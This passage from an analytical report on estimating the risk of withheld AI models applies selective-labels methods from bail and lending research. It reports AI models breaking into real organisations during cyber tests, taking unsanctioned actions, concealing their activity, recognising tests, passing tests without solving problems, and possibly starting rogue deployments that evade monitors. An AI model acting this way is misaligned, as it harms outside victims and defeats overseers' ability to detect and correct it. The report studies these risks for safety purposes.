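| If all were released: quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% |
| If all were released: local linear fit | 34.6% | 43.6% |
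| If all were released: bounds from pooled data | 20.4–43.7% | 23.1–53.6% |
| If all were released: bounds judge by judge | 28.1–39.2% | 32.3–43.5% |

Comparing judges cut the width of the bounds by more than half, without assuming anything about how risk changes with leniency. For Black defendants, the local linear estimate is at the top of the narrower range, which is some reason for caution about the extrapolation. Allowing for sampling error widens that range to 29.2–49.1%.

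The extrapolation doesn't require judges to rank defendants alike. In a simple model that Arnold and colleagues describe, the straight line is correct if lenient judges predict misconduct as well as strict ones on average. The quadratic curve also allows skill to change steadily with leniency. Such a change in skill could matter a lot for AI developers, since a company with a strict gate may also have better tests.

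The researchers also checked their method on a quantity they could calculate for every defendant, the misconduct rate predicted from recorded characteristics. Extrapolating from released defendants gave nearly the right averages. This is encouraging, but the check covers only recorded characteristics, and unrecorded ones cause most of the difficulty.

In New York, marginal risks were well above the average risk. Across judges, each additional release of a Black defendant was associated with about 0.5 additional cases of misconduct, compared with a misconduct rate of 32.9% among all Black defendants released. As in the three-gate example, the average rises only modestly even though the risk is much higher among the people whom only lenient judges release.

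### Testing a new gate on a lenient gate's records

A developer may want to compare its reviewers with a new automated test. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes a way to do this, called contraction, which starts with the most lenient decision-maker's cases and removes the ones that the new test scores as riskiest. The paper tries the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

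Suppose the lenient gate in the example released 180 of 200 candidates, and 27 of those 180 caused an incident. To compare the new test with the middle gate, the analyst needs a release rate of 75%, or 150 of the 200 candidates. The analyst gets there by removing the 30 released models that the test rates as most dangerous. If 15 of those 30 caused an incident, then 12 of the remaining 150 did, a rate of 8%. The middle gate's rate is 10%, so the new test appears to select better.

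The comparison assumes that the test would also reject the 20 models that the lenient gate held back. If the test would have passed 10 of them, the outcomes of 10 of its 150 choices are unknown, which could change its incident rate by up to 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call contraction a heuristic. It can't evaluate a gate that would release more than 90% of candidates. A developer can therefore use contraction to evaluate a stricter gate, but it gives no information about the models that even the loosest gate rejects.

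### Telling a strict gate to release more

Knowing the marginal risk between two gates may not be enough to predict what happens when a strict developer loosens its gate. Kolesár and colleagues examined a quota that would make the strictest 90% of New York's judges match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. Without an assumption that limits how much judges disagree, the misconduct rate of the newly released defendants could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because the strict judges might meet the quota by releasing people whom no judge had released before.

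The same problem arises with the three gates. Suppose the middle developer decides to release 90% of its candidates, up from 75%. If it adds the models that only the lenient gate passes, their risk is 40%. But it could instead add the 10% that no gate has released, plus 5% from the group that only the lenient gate passes. There is no field data on the 10%, and the 5% could be all harmful or all harmless, so the risk of the added models could again be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

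A limit on disagreement makes the range informative. Suppose that after the change, the middle gate would reject at most 2% of the models that the lenient gate passes, or 1.8% of all candidates. The share of candidates that are released and harmful can then differ from the lenient gate's 13.5% by at most 1.8 percentage points, so it is between 11.7% and 15.3%. Subtracting the original 7.5% and dividing by 15% gives a risk of 28% to 52% for the added models.

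Kolesár and colleagues used criminal appeals in São Paulo, where at least three judges rule on each case, to limit how much strict and lenient judges could disagree. After adjusting for New York's release rates, the limits were 2.5% for Black defendants and 2.1% for white defendants. They narrowed the possible misconduct rates of the newly released to 44.9–58.0% and 35.7–76.9%, respectively. These limits are quite strict, and judges who sit together may agree more than judges who decide alone.

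The researchers also tried assuming that newly released defendants would be riskier than those already released but safer than those still in jail. For Black defendants, this assumption gave a range of 32.3–66.5% with no limit on disagreement. The equivalent assumption for AI seems reasonable if a developer loosens its gate by admitting the models that came closest to passing, but less so if it makes exceptions for commercially valuable models.

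Sending every case to the most lenient judges would avoid the problem, because their record shows what happens when they decide. Among the newly released, the estimated misconduct rate would be 53.2% for Black defendants and 56.6% for white defendants. Similarly, a developer that adopted another company's whole gate, including its reviewers, could use that gate's record with more confidence than a developer that copied only its release rate.

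### Do AI developers provide such comparisons?

AI releases rarely meet the conditions that make the bail studies work. The candidates at each gate must be comparable, and the gate must affect harm only by determining which models are released. Estimating marginal risks also requires that the gates rank models similarly.

Companies differ in strictness, but each one assesses its own models, so a low release rate might reflect a strict gate or unusually dangerous candidates. The number of recorded incidents depends on a company's safeguards, customers and monitoring as well as its gate. Companies probably also rank models differently, since Anthropic's policy weighs a model's benefits and the dangers already posed by rivals' models.

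A regulator could measure the disagreement directly, as the São Paulo panels did for bail, by giving reviewers from several companies the same anonymised test results and asking which models they would release. This would replace a guess about the companies' rankings with evidence, though it wouldn't make their candidates comparable.

When a single company changes its policy, more things stay constant, but the models change as well. Suppose a developer moves from the strict gate to the middle one, and its incident rate rises from 6% to 10%. The simple calculation puts the risk of the newly admitted models at 26%. But if growing capabilities had meanwhile raised the risk of the models that would have passed the strict gate from 6% to 8%, the correct figure would be (7.5 − 0.6 × 8)/15, or 18%.

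Companies also change their policies in response to danger. OpenAI was rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face break-in, so incident rates before and after the change could differ for reasons unrelated to the gate. A new policy may also bring new safeguards or better incident reporting. An analyst with a release log can reduce these problems by applying both sets of rules to the same candidates and looking at the outcomes of those that only the looser rules would admit.

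Comparing countries could provide the closest match between released and withheld models, because a company might release a model in one country and withhold the same model in another. Field data from the first country would then give some evidence about the risk of models that the second rejects. However, the users, languages and reporting laws would differ, and an attacker in one country can harm people in another. If the company withheld the model because of a privacy dispute, the decision would also be weak evidence of how dangerous the model was. Models not released in any country would still have no public record.

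Small samples would make all of these comparisons imprecise. With 40 candidates at each gate, the standard error of the 26% marginal risk would be about 36 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 2,000 candidates per gate. New York's judges had about 2,200 cases each, but no AI developer is likely to put that many distinct models through a release decision.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

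In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a stricter gate than Anthropic's. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that a directive on 12 June suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

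ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted it after reviewing national security concerns.

Fable 5 was publicly available, then unavailable, then available again, so the episode resembles a natural experiment. It provides only one observation about a gate, however many customers lost access, because Mythos 5 was already restricted to trusted partners and did not move in or out of public release.

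The restored version may not have been comparable with the withdrawn one either. According to The American Bazaar's *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. If incidents were rarer in July than in early June, the stronger safeguards could be the reason.

A drop in incidents during the ban would also be hard to interpret. Some users, including malicious ones, would have switched to other models, so total harm might hardly have changed even if Fable 5 was dangerous. And the ban was too short to reveal much. A model with a 10% chance of causing a serious incident in six months has about a 1% chance of causing one in 18 days, if the risk is spread evenly.

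The most useful evidence from the episode is Fable 5's record since July. A looser gate had passed the model before a strict one rejected it, and such cases make comparisons between gates informative. But one model can't establish a marginal risk, and its record describes the version the government accepted. The episode also gives almost no information about ranking, because a decision about a single underlying model doesn't show how the government would have ranked other candidates.

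### Models on either side of a pass mark

Researchers can also find comparable candidates by looking at models that scored just above and just below a pass mark. A regression discontinuity study does this with people, for example by comparing students who barely won a scholarship with students who barely missed it. Their scores are almost the same, so a jump in later outcomes at the cutoff is probably an effect of the scholarship.

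AI models below the cutoff have no field outcomes, so the analyst can only extrapolate from those just above it. Arnold and colleagues compare their own extrapolation to a version of this design that leaves out cases near the cutoff and so must extend the pattern across the gap.

Lowering the pass mark would provide real outcomes for only a few more models. In the version of the forty-candidate example with a pass mark of 60, releasing the four models that narrowly failed would reveal one incident. That is a rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 81%. This rate would also be a poor estimate for the six models that clearly failed, four of which would have caused an incident.

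Developers can also make models on either side of the mark less comparable by retraining those that narrowly fail until they narrowly pass, which may only hide their faults. An unusual number of scores just above the mark is a warning sign. If 9 models scored 60–62 and only 1 scored 57–59, and each was equally likely to land on either side, 9 or more of the 10 would pass by chance about 1% of the time.

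Leaving out the scores closest to the mark reduces this problem, but it also removes the most similar models and leaves even fewer to compare. In the forty-candidate example, no model scored between 55 and 70, so there would be nothing to leave out.

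## Obtaining outcomes for held-back models

An analyst can't learn about a model that every developer would hold back by comparing gates. Someone has to run the model and record what happens. A developer can do this with its own staff, in tests, with selected customers or, if the possible harm is small enough, with the public. The first three settings differ from an ordinary release, so an analyst has to work out what each result implies about one.

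### Internal use

A company's own staff are often the first to use a model for real work. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that the company deployed Claude Mythos Preview internally first, for research, model training and security, and then offered it to a small set of outside customers.

The main advantage of internal use over testing is that the tasks are real. Evaluation awareness is a much smaller problem than in most tests, but OpenAI still found signs of it in 0.76% of its staff's real coding tasks, so Anthropic's description of internal-use data as "inherently immune" to it is slightly too strong. Anthropic accepts that internal use may be less varied and less adversarial than its tests, and so may not reveal behaviour that appears only in strange or extreme situations.

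An analyst can correct for a different mix of tasks by weighting the failure rate for each kind of task by its share of public use:

public rate = Σ (share of public use × internal failure rate for that kind of use)

Suppose staff give a model 900,000 coding tasks, of which 9 go badly wrong (1 per 100,000), and 100,000 writing tasks, of which 4 do (4 per 100,000). The internal failure rate is 1.3 per 100,000. If public use would be 30% coding, 68% writing and 2% attempts at misuse, coding and writing would contribute 0.3 × 1 + 0.68 × 4, or about 3 failures per 100,000 tasks. The staff never attempted misuse, so the failure rate for the last 2% could be anything from 0% to 100%. The public rate therefore lies between 3 and about 2,000 per 100,000, and almost all of that range comes from the untested misuse.

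Internal use can also provide outcomes for versions that never reach the public. All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed in its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, which staff had used extensively and some outside pilot users had tried. Anthropic then changed the training, so counting those incidents against the final version would overstate its risk. Deleting them, however, would remove some of the few real outcomes for held-back candidates. Giving each version its own row in the release log avoids both mistakes.

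### Three incidents in 141,006 test runs

Tests can include dangerous tasks that staff would never give a model. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own records.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all of them break-ins at real organisations that the OECD's database also lists. The models involved were the publicly available Opus 4.7, the restricted Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

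Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models had their usual safety training but not the additional safeguards that Anthropic adds for general release.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2 per 100,000. That rate can't sensibly be applied to ordinary conversations, where it would predict about 21,000 break-ins per billion, because the runs were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards off and no ordinary users. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

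The choice of denominator is also arbitrary. Anthropic reported in a later assessment that the first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is less than 1 per 100 million, about 2,600 times lower than the first figure. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts from situations where a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become safer.

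Incidents are also hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions in which models tried to compromise real people or organisations during tests where it had deliberately given them internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* notes that the researchers traced the actions to "a few connected behaviors", so treating them as 19 independent incidents would exaggerate the evidence.

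Test incidents are more useful for estimating how a model behaves once it is in a dangerous situation. The chance of harm in the field is then

P(harm) = P(situation arises) × P(harm given the situation)

Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a comparable situation arose in one of every million tasks given to AI agents, the expected rate before any safeguards would be 0.8 harmful actions per million tasks for Mythos 5 and 0.3 for the newer models. The actual frequency of such situations has to come from records of real use, not from the simulation. Anthropic is also cautious about the 30% figure because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment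 was simulated.

One good outcome from a held-back model is weak evidence even about that model. The internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, and Anthropic at first took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs.

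Anthropic still treated the incidents as evidence about risk in general. Axios reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the estimated risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The increase seems reasonable because the incidents revealed more severe misalignment than the company's pre-release audits had indicated, though they can't show how often it would occur in public use.

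### METR's assessment of four companies

Developers choose which internal results to publish, so outsiders need a way to examine held-back models directly. The most extensive attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' private reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used them.

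METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It considered whether the agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether an attempt could succeed. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and shut them down.

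This is an overall judgement about risk inside the companies, so an analyst can't use it as a value of *Y* for any held-back model. The design still suits held-back models better than the usual assessment at release, which never happens for a model that stays internal. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR argues that periodic assessments of whole companies are much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of single models at release.

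The companies could, however, leave the pilot without any announcement before they approved the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions.

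Silent withdrawal adds another selection step. Suppose ten companies begin an assessment, four of them have alarming results, and two of those four withdraw. The published report covers the remaining eight companies, and 25% of them have alarming results, compared with 40% of the original ten. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that ten companies started. In METR's pilot, readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that took part.

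If companies withdraw or redact mostly to hide bad news, alarming conclusions are more trustworthy than reassuring ones. METR found that small rogue deployments were plausible even though companies had chances to remove evidence of this. Its finding that agents could not make those deployments robust calls for more caution, because a company with contrary evidence had a reason to withdraw. Publishing how many companies start and how many finish an assessment would reveal withdrawals without naming anyone. METR tentatively plans a similar assessment for late 2026 and says that future ones should have clearer disclosure standards.

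### What selected users can show

A restricted release lets outsiders put a model to real use while excluding most people who might misuse it. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic gave cyber defenders early access to the model through Project Glasswing, whose named launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month, about 50 partners together found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

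Anthropic also ran its own scan of open-source software. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 flaws the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

These figures are good evidence of what the model can do, but very weak evidence of how often the public would misuse it. Suppose 1 in 10,000 members of the public would use the model for a cyberattack. If 50 organisations each gave access to 100 randomly chosen people, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of the 5,000 was an attacker. The chance is far lower if those people are vetted security staff, while a public release to 10 million people would reach about 1,000 attackers.

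The partners' success was a reason for concern about general release, because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In the same update, Anthropic said it had not released such models to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. An analyst who looked only at incidents among the partners could have concluded that general release posed little risk.

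People the developer did not choose may also gain access. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release, helped by a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks, which is mildly reassuring, but one group that attracted press attention is not a representative sample of unauthorised users.

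Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public less than three months after giving only a handful of organisations access to a model of the same class. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that, in early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

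Fable 5's public record is therefore direct evidence about the model with its safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards, because the missing 5% of sessions are concentrated in the subjects where Anthropic expected the most danger. The record of the other 95% could be almost useless for estimating the risk in those missing sessions.

Anthropic keeps data from these models for 30 days and then, in almost all cases, deletes it. The data helps it investigate attacks it discovers soon after they happen. But if the outcome being measured is an incident within six months, investigators may have to explain one discovered late without the conversations that led to it.

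Developers could learn more from a staged release by choosing some early users at random from everyone who applies. Those users would then differ from the other applicants only by chance. If 10,000 of them had no serious incident, the upper limit on the rate, by the rule of three, would be about 3 incidents per 10,000 users over the same period. That would still allow about 3,000 incidents among 10 million similar users. Random selection also works poorly for harms caused by determined attackers, who may not apply until they learn that the model is useful to them.

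### Releasing some models at random

Lenders sometimes approve applicants at random, as in the data that Kozodoi and colleagues used. An AI developer could in principle do the same by randomly releasing some models below its pass mark. If it released each with a probability of 20%, each released model would represent five models below the mark, and no hidden reason could have influenced which ones were released.

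Releasing held-back models at random would be a bad idea when the outcome being studied is serious harm. In the forty-candidate example, 5 of the 10 held-back models would cause a serious incident, so releasing 3 of the 10 at random would cause an average of 1.5 serious incidents.

They would also learn little. If 1 of the 3 caused an incident, between 1 and 8 of the ten models could be harmful. Even if 8 were, a sample of 3 would include exactly one of them about 7% of the time. The range of possible risk across all forty candidates would narrow from 7.5–32.5% to 10–27.5%.

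A lender's own loss on a bad loan is limited to roughly the amount it lent, and it chose to take that risk. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack did not agree to take part in an experiment, and their losses have no comparable limit. The developer also can't always stop the harm, because it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't retrieve every copy of weights it has published.

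Random release is therefore acceptable only where the possible harm is small and reversible. A developer might use it for models that narrowly failed because they were clumsy, slow or refused harmless requests too often, provided it had separately ruled out serious dangers. The developer would need to keep the models on its own servers, limit the number of users and decide beforehand when to withdraw them.

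The result would apply only to the models in the lottery. Suppose the developers had held back 6 of the 10 models for commercial reasons and 4 for safety reasons. If they released 3 of the 6 at random and none caused an incident, at most 3 of those 6 could be harmful. The upper limit on the overall risk would fall from 32.5% to 25%, but the developers would learn nothing new about the 4 models held back for safety reasons.

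### Choosing what to audit

Internal trials, restricted releases and detailed tests all cost money and staff time, so a developer may be able to investigate only some of its held-back models. Mansouri provides a rule for choosing. It starts from the bounds on tail risk that a chosen Γ allows, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost:

priority = (highest risk − lowest risk) × difference in loss / (β × cost)

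The first term is the range of risk that Γ allows for the case. The second is how much the event would change the loss above the tail's threshold. As before, β is the share of cases in the tail. The analyst audits the highest-priority case first and continues until the remaining uncertainty is small enough or the budget runs out.

An outcome can be very uncertain and still not be worth recovering. Mansouri's loss is the squared error of a prediction, so a formula that always predicts a 50% chance of default has a loss of 0.25 whether or not the borrower repays. Learning whether the borrower repaid would not change the estimate of that formula's losses. For the same reason, choosing the cases with the most uncertain predictions can waste much of an audit budget.

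He tested the rule on loans whose outcomes were known, after hiding slightly more than half of them. He looked at the worst 5% of losses, with Γ set to 3 and the same cost for every outcome. When the rule chose which hidden outcomes to recover, recovering about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty. Choosing at random removed only 16%, because a random sixth of the cases accounts for about a sixth of the uncertainty on average.

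The 61% figure applies to one fixed predictor and one fixed loss threshold. In a second test, Mansouri retrained the predictor after each batch of recovered outcomes, and the median width of the range fell from 0.097 to 0.035 under his rule. The final predictor did slightly better on the worst losses than it did under random choice (0.854 against 0.868) but slightly worse on average (0.136 against 0.135). The rule can reduce uncertainty about tail risk, but it doesn't necessarily produce the best predictor.

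### Auditing the ten held-back models

The same rule can rank the held-back models in the forty-candidate example. Take the version where an incident costs $10 million for a model with a good score and $100 million for one with a poor score. Suppose two of the six held-back models with poor scores are also strong hackers, so auditing them safely requires an expensive isolated network. The table uses average loss instead of tail loss, so the threshold is zero and β is 1.

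| Held-back models | Risk with Γ = 3 | Uncertainty per model | Cost of audit | Uncertainty removed per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with good scores | 1.7–13.6% | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 |
| 4 with poor scores | 7.7–42.9% | $35.2 million | $2 million | $17.6 |
| 2 with poor scores, strong hackers | 7.7–42.9% | $35.2 million | $20 million | $1.8 |

With a budget of $8 million, the developer should audit the four ordinary models with poor scores. This would remove 65% of the uncertainty about the total loss. Auditing four models chosen at random would remove 40% on average and cost $20 million.

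The rule puts the two hacking models last because the example assumes that their incidents would cost no more than those of other models with poor scores. If a hacking incident could cost $2 billion, auditing these two models would remove about $35 of uncertainty per dollar spent, and the rule would put them first. The analyst has to choose the assumed losses before the audit, and they can matter more than anything in the field data.

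Audit priorities also depend on Γ. Setting Γ to 1 assumes that hidden reasons are unimportant. The range then has no width and every audit has a priority of zero, so the analyst will see no reason to run one.

Mansouri's audits recover outcomes that already exist, such as those in hospital records held by another provider. He notes that learning whether someone would have repaid a loan they never received requires an experiment or further assumptions. A held-back model also has no public outcomes to recover, so an audit of one has to rely on a substitute, such as a long internal trial, a closed trial with selected users or deployment simulation.

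A substitute outcome, such as an audit result, can leave the analyst less certain than before. Suppose an audit flags 80% of harmful models and 20% of harmless ones. For a model with a poor score, a clean result narrows the range of possible risk from 7.7–42.9% to 2–16%, but a flag widens it to 25–75%. The flag is still useful because it shows that the model is probably more dangerous than the developer thought. However, the 65% reduction in the example holds only if every audit gives a definite answer.

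Audit results can also cast doubt on the assumed value of Γ. Suppose audits showed that all four ordinary models with poor scores were harmful. If Γ is 3, each model's risk is at most 42.9%, so four independent models would all be harmful at most about 3% of the time. The analyst should then reconsider that value. Mansouri's rule keeps the original limits for the models that remain unaudited, so the analyst has to decide separately whether to widen them.

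Choosing models because they are cheap to audit creates another selected sample. Results from the four ordinary models may be a poor guide to the two hackers, even though all six scored poorly. Within a group of models that cost about the same to audit and have similar possible losses, the developer should choose at random which ones to audit. This keeps almost all of the rule's efficiency and gives the developer better grounds for applying the results to the rest of the group.

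## Carrying a safety record over to a future model

Audits and internal trials can only test models that exist, so until a developer has trained its next model, all the evidence about that model's risk comes from earlier ones. Developers already reason from old models to new ones, and Anthropic has published its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to check each step.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

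The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the argument for Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. It concerns "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently across many kinds of work and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Anthropic had deployed its earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, very widely, sometimes for high-stakes work.
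2. If any of them had consistently pursued such goals, people would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any.
4. Anthropic's training process therefore tends to produce models without such goals, at least when they broadly resemble past ones.
5. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability.
6. Opus 4.6 is therefore very unlikely to have such goals.

Anthropic acknowledges limits to this argument. A developer can't use it to show in advance that all its future models will be safe, because the argument requires field experience with a similarly trained model that is not dramatically less capable. Someone could also change a model's goals by secretly planting examples in its training data, even if nothing else about the training changed. And a model with harmful goals might behave well for months because it could not risk being caught. Anthropic considers this very unlikely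 without "intermediate failures", less successful attempts that would have revealed the danger first. The company also relies on tests of the model's alignment and on evidence that the model is too poor at deception to fool them, but it doesn't consider any of these sufficient alone.

By April, Anthropic was already giving the argument less weight for Claude Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

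The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies the argument to Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is unlikely in both, given experience with earlier models. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, and severe if it could contribute to a catastrophe on Anthropic's list.

The argument depends more on Step 5 here than it did in February. Mowshowitz notes that the August report covers events only up to 15 July. By then Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, had been public for only a few weeks. Most of the long public record therefore came from Opus 4.6 and its predecessors, which were considerably weaker than Model 2.

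### Why the risk rating rose

Anthropic kept the argument from earlier models when the cybersecurity incidents led it to raise its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it had become less sure that they were right. Mowshowitz agrees with the higher rating for much the same reason, and says he would want it even if he accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims.

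The incidents mainly cast doubt on step 2, the assumption that people would notice warning signs. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it only in August. When the company reported in February that it had seen no serious warning signs, its records already contained this incident, which involved a version of the model under discussion.

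Anthropic had told the model it was working in a simulation, so the break-in is not good evidence of coherent harmful goals. But it shows that a serious event can go unnoticed for seven months. Mowshowitz similarly objects that Anthropic says it would notice if its models misbehaved badly, yet it found the other three break-ins only after events at OpenAI prompted a review.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

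METR also reviewed Anthropic's reasoning, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. With that access, reviewers can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but they can't search the transcripts for warning signs that Anthropic missed. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

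### What twenty clean models show

A clean record is weaker evidence about a developer's training process than it seems, even if people notice every harmful model the developer releases. Suppose a developer has released 20 models, none of which has proved harmful, and an analyst wants to know whether its training process produces harmful models 10% or 1% of the time. Assume that the models are independent, and that the gate stops 90% of harmful models and passes all harmless ones.

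Of 1,000 candidates from the 10% process, 100 are harmful. The gate passes 10 of these along with the 900 harmless ones, so 10 of the 910 released models are harmful, or 1.1%. Of 1,000 candidates from the 1% process, 10 are harmful and the gate passes 1 of them, so 1 of the 991 released models is harmful, or 0.1%. In general, if a share *h* of candidates is harmful, the harmful share of released models is

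0.1*h* / (0.1*h* + 1 − *h*)

The chance that 20 released models are all harmless is 1 minus this share, raised to the power of 20.

| | 10% process | 1% process | Evidence for the 1% process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clean models, no gate | 0.90²⁰ = 12.2% | 0.99²⁰ = 81.8% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 20 clean models, with the gate | 0.989²⁰ = 80.2% | 0.999²⁰ = 98.0% | 1.2 to 1 |

An analyst who initially considered the two processes equally likely would be 87% confident in the 1% process after 20 clean models without a gate, but only 55% confident with one. With the gate, about 190 clean models would provide as much evidence as 20 do without it.

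The record is also consistent with much worse processes. Twenty clean releases put the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of released models at 14%. With this gate, 14% of released models would be harmful if 62% of candidates were.

If people notice only half of the harmful models that reach the public, the evidence ratio with the gate falls only slightly, from 1.2:1 to 1.1:1, because the gate had already removed most of the evidence. Without a gate, the ratio would fall from 6.7:1 to 2.5:1.

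A release log can restore the evidence that the gate removed, because the two processes lead to different numbers of held-back models. The gate would stop about 9% of candidates from the 10% process and 0.9% from the 1% process. If the log shows 20 clean releases and no held-back models, the evidence again favours the 1% process by 6.7 to 1. Each held-back model divides that ratio by ten, so with one held-back model the evidence would favour the 10% process by 1.5 to 1. False alarms make held-back models less informative. If the gate also stopped 10% of harmless models, one held-back model would reduce the ratio only to 4 to 1.

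### When the next model can pass the gate

A clean record is evidence about the training process and the gate together. A process that produces harmful models 10% of the time has an 80% chance of yielding 20 clean releases with this gate, while one that produces them 1% of the time has an 82% chance with no gate at all. Field data would therefore be of little use in distinguishing a dangerous process with a good gate from a much safer process with none.

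The difference matters once a harmful model can pass the gate, for instance because it recognises when it is being tested. For the analyst who is 55% confident in the 1% process after 20 clean releases, the chance that the next model is harmful when released is about 0.55% if the gate works as well on it as it did on the others. If the gate no longer stops harmful models, the chance is about 5%, nine times as high. The record of 20 clean releases is the same in both cases, so it can't show that the gate has failed.

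Developers have a reasonable reply, which is that they don't just count clean models. Anthropic's argument depends on how closely the new model resembles the last one. That leads to a different calculation:

P(next model harmful) ≤ P(last model harmful) + P(next model harmful, given that the last was harmless)

If a long record reduces the first term to 0.5%, and the changes in training have a 2% chance of introducing a new harm, the next model's risk before it reaches the gate is at most 2.5%. The second term is small when the two models are similar, but further use of the old model can't reduce it. It grows when a developer holds models back. For example, if two successive models stay internal and the third is released, three rounds of changes separate the third model from the last one with a public record. At 2% each, the second term is about 6%.

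Monitoring is meant to keep the first term small. In February, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands of more than 90% of its staff. The supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks designed to be subtle. In real use it raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other AI models filtered and summarised these flags, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The 91% figure applies only to the supervisor, because Anthropic had not tested the filter in the same way. Anthropic also acknowledged that its follow-up investigations might miss subtle misbehaviour that left no obvious proof.

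Anthropic also compared what it saw before and after release. The less serious faults that appeared after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that passed tests without solving the problem, had generally appeared in testing too. This is useful evidence that pre-release testing detects visible faults, but it can't show how many faults both the tests and the users missed.

The developer's best answer to the worry about a model that hides its goals is that intermediate failures should appear first. If the ability to deceive improves gradually, the first models to try it should do it badly, and people should catch some of them. But a working gate would catch these models before release, so their failures would appear in the developer's log and not in the public record. Outsiders who see no such failures therefore can't conclude that there were none.

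It is also unclear what would count as the early failure that the argument says should come first. Anthropic reported in April that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively concealed what they were doing. It judged that this behaviour did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm, because the model seemed to be trying to finish difficult tasks. A sceptic could say this was such an early failure. Developers could make the argument easier to test by listing in advance which failures would change their minds.

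### Conservative Bayesian inference

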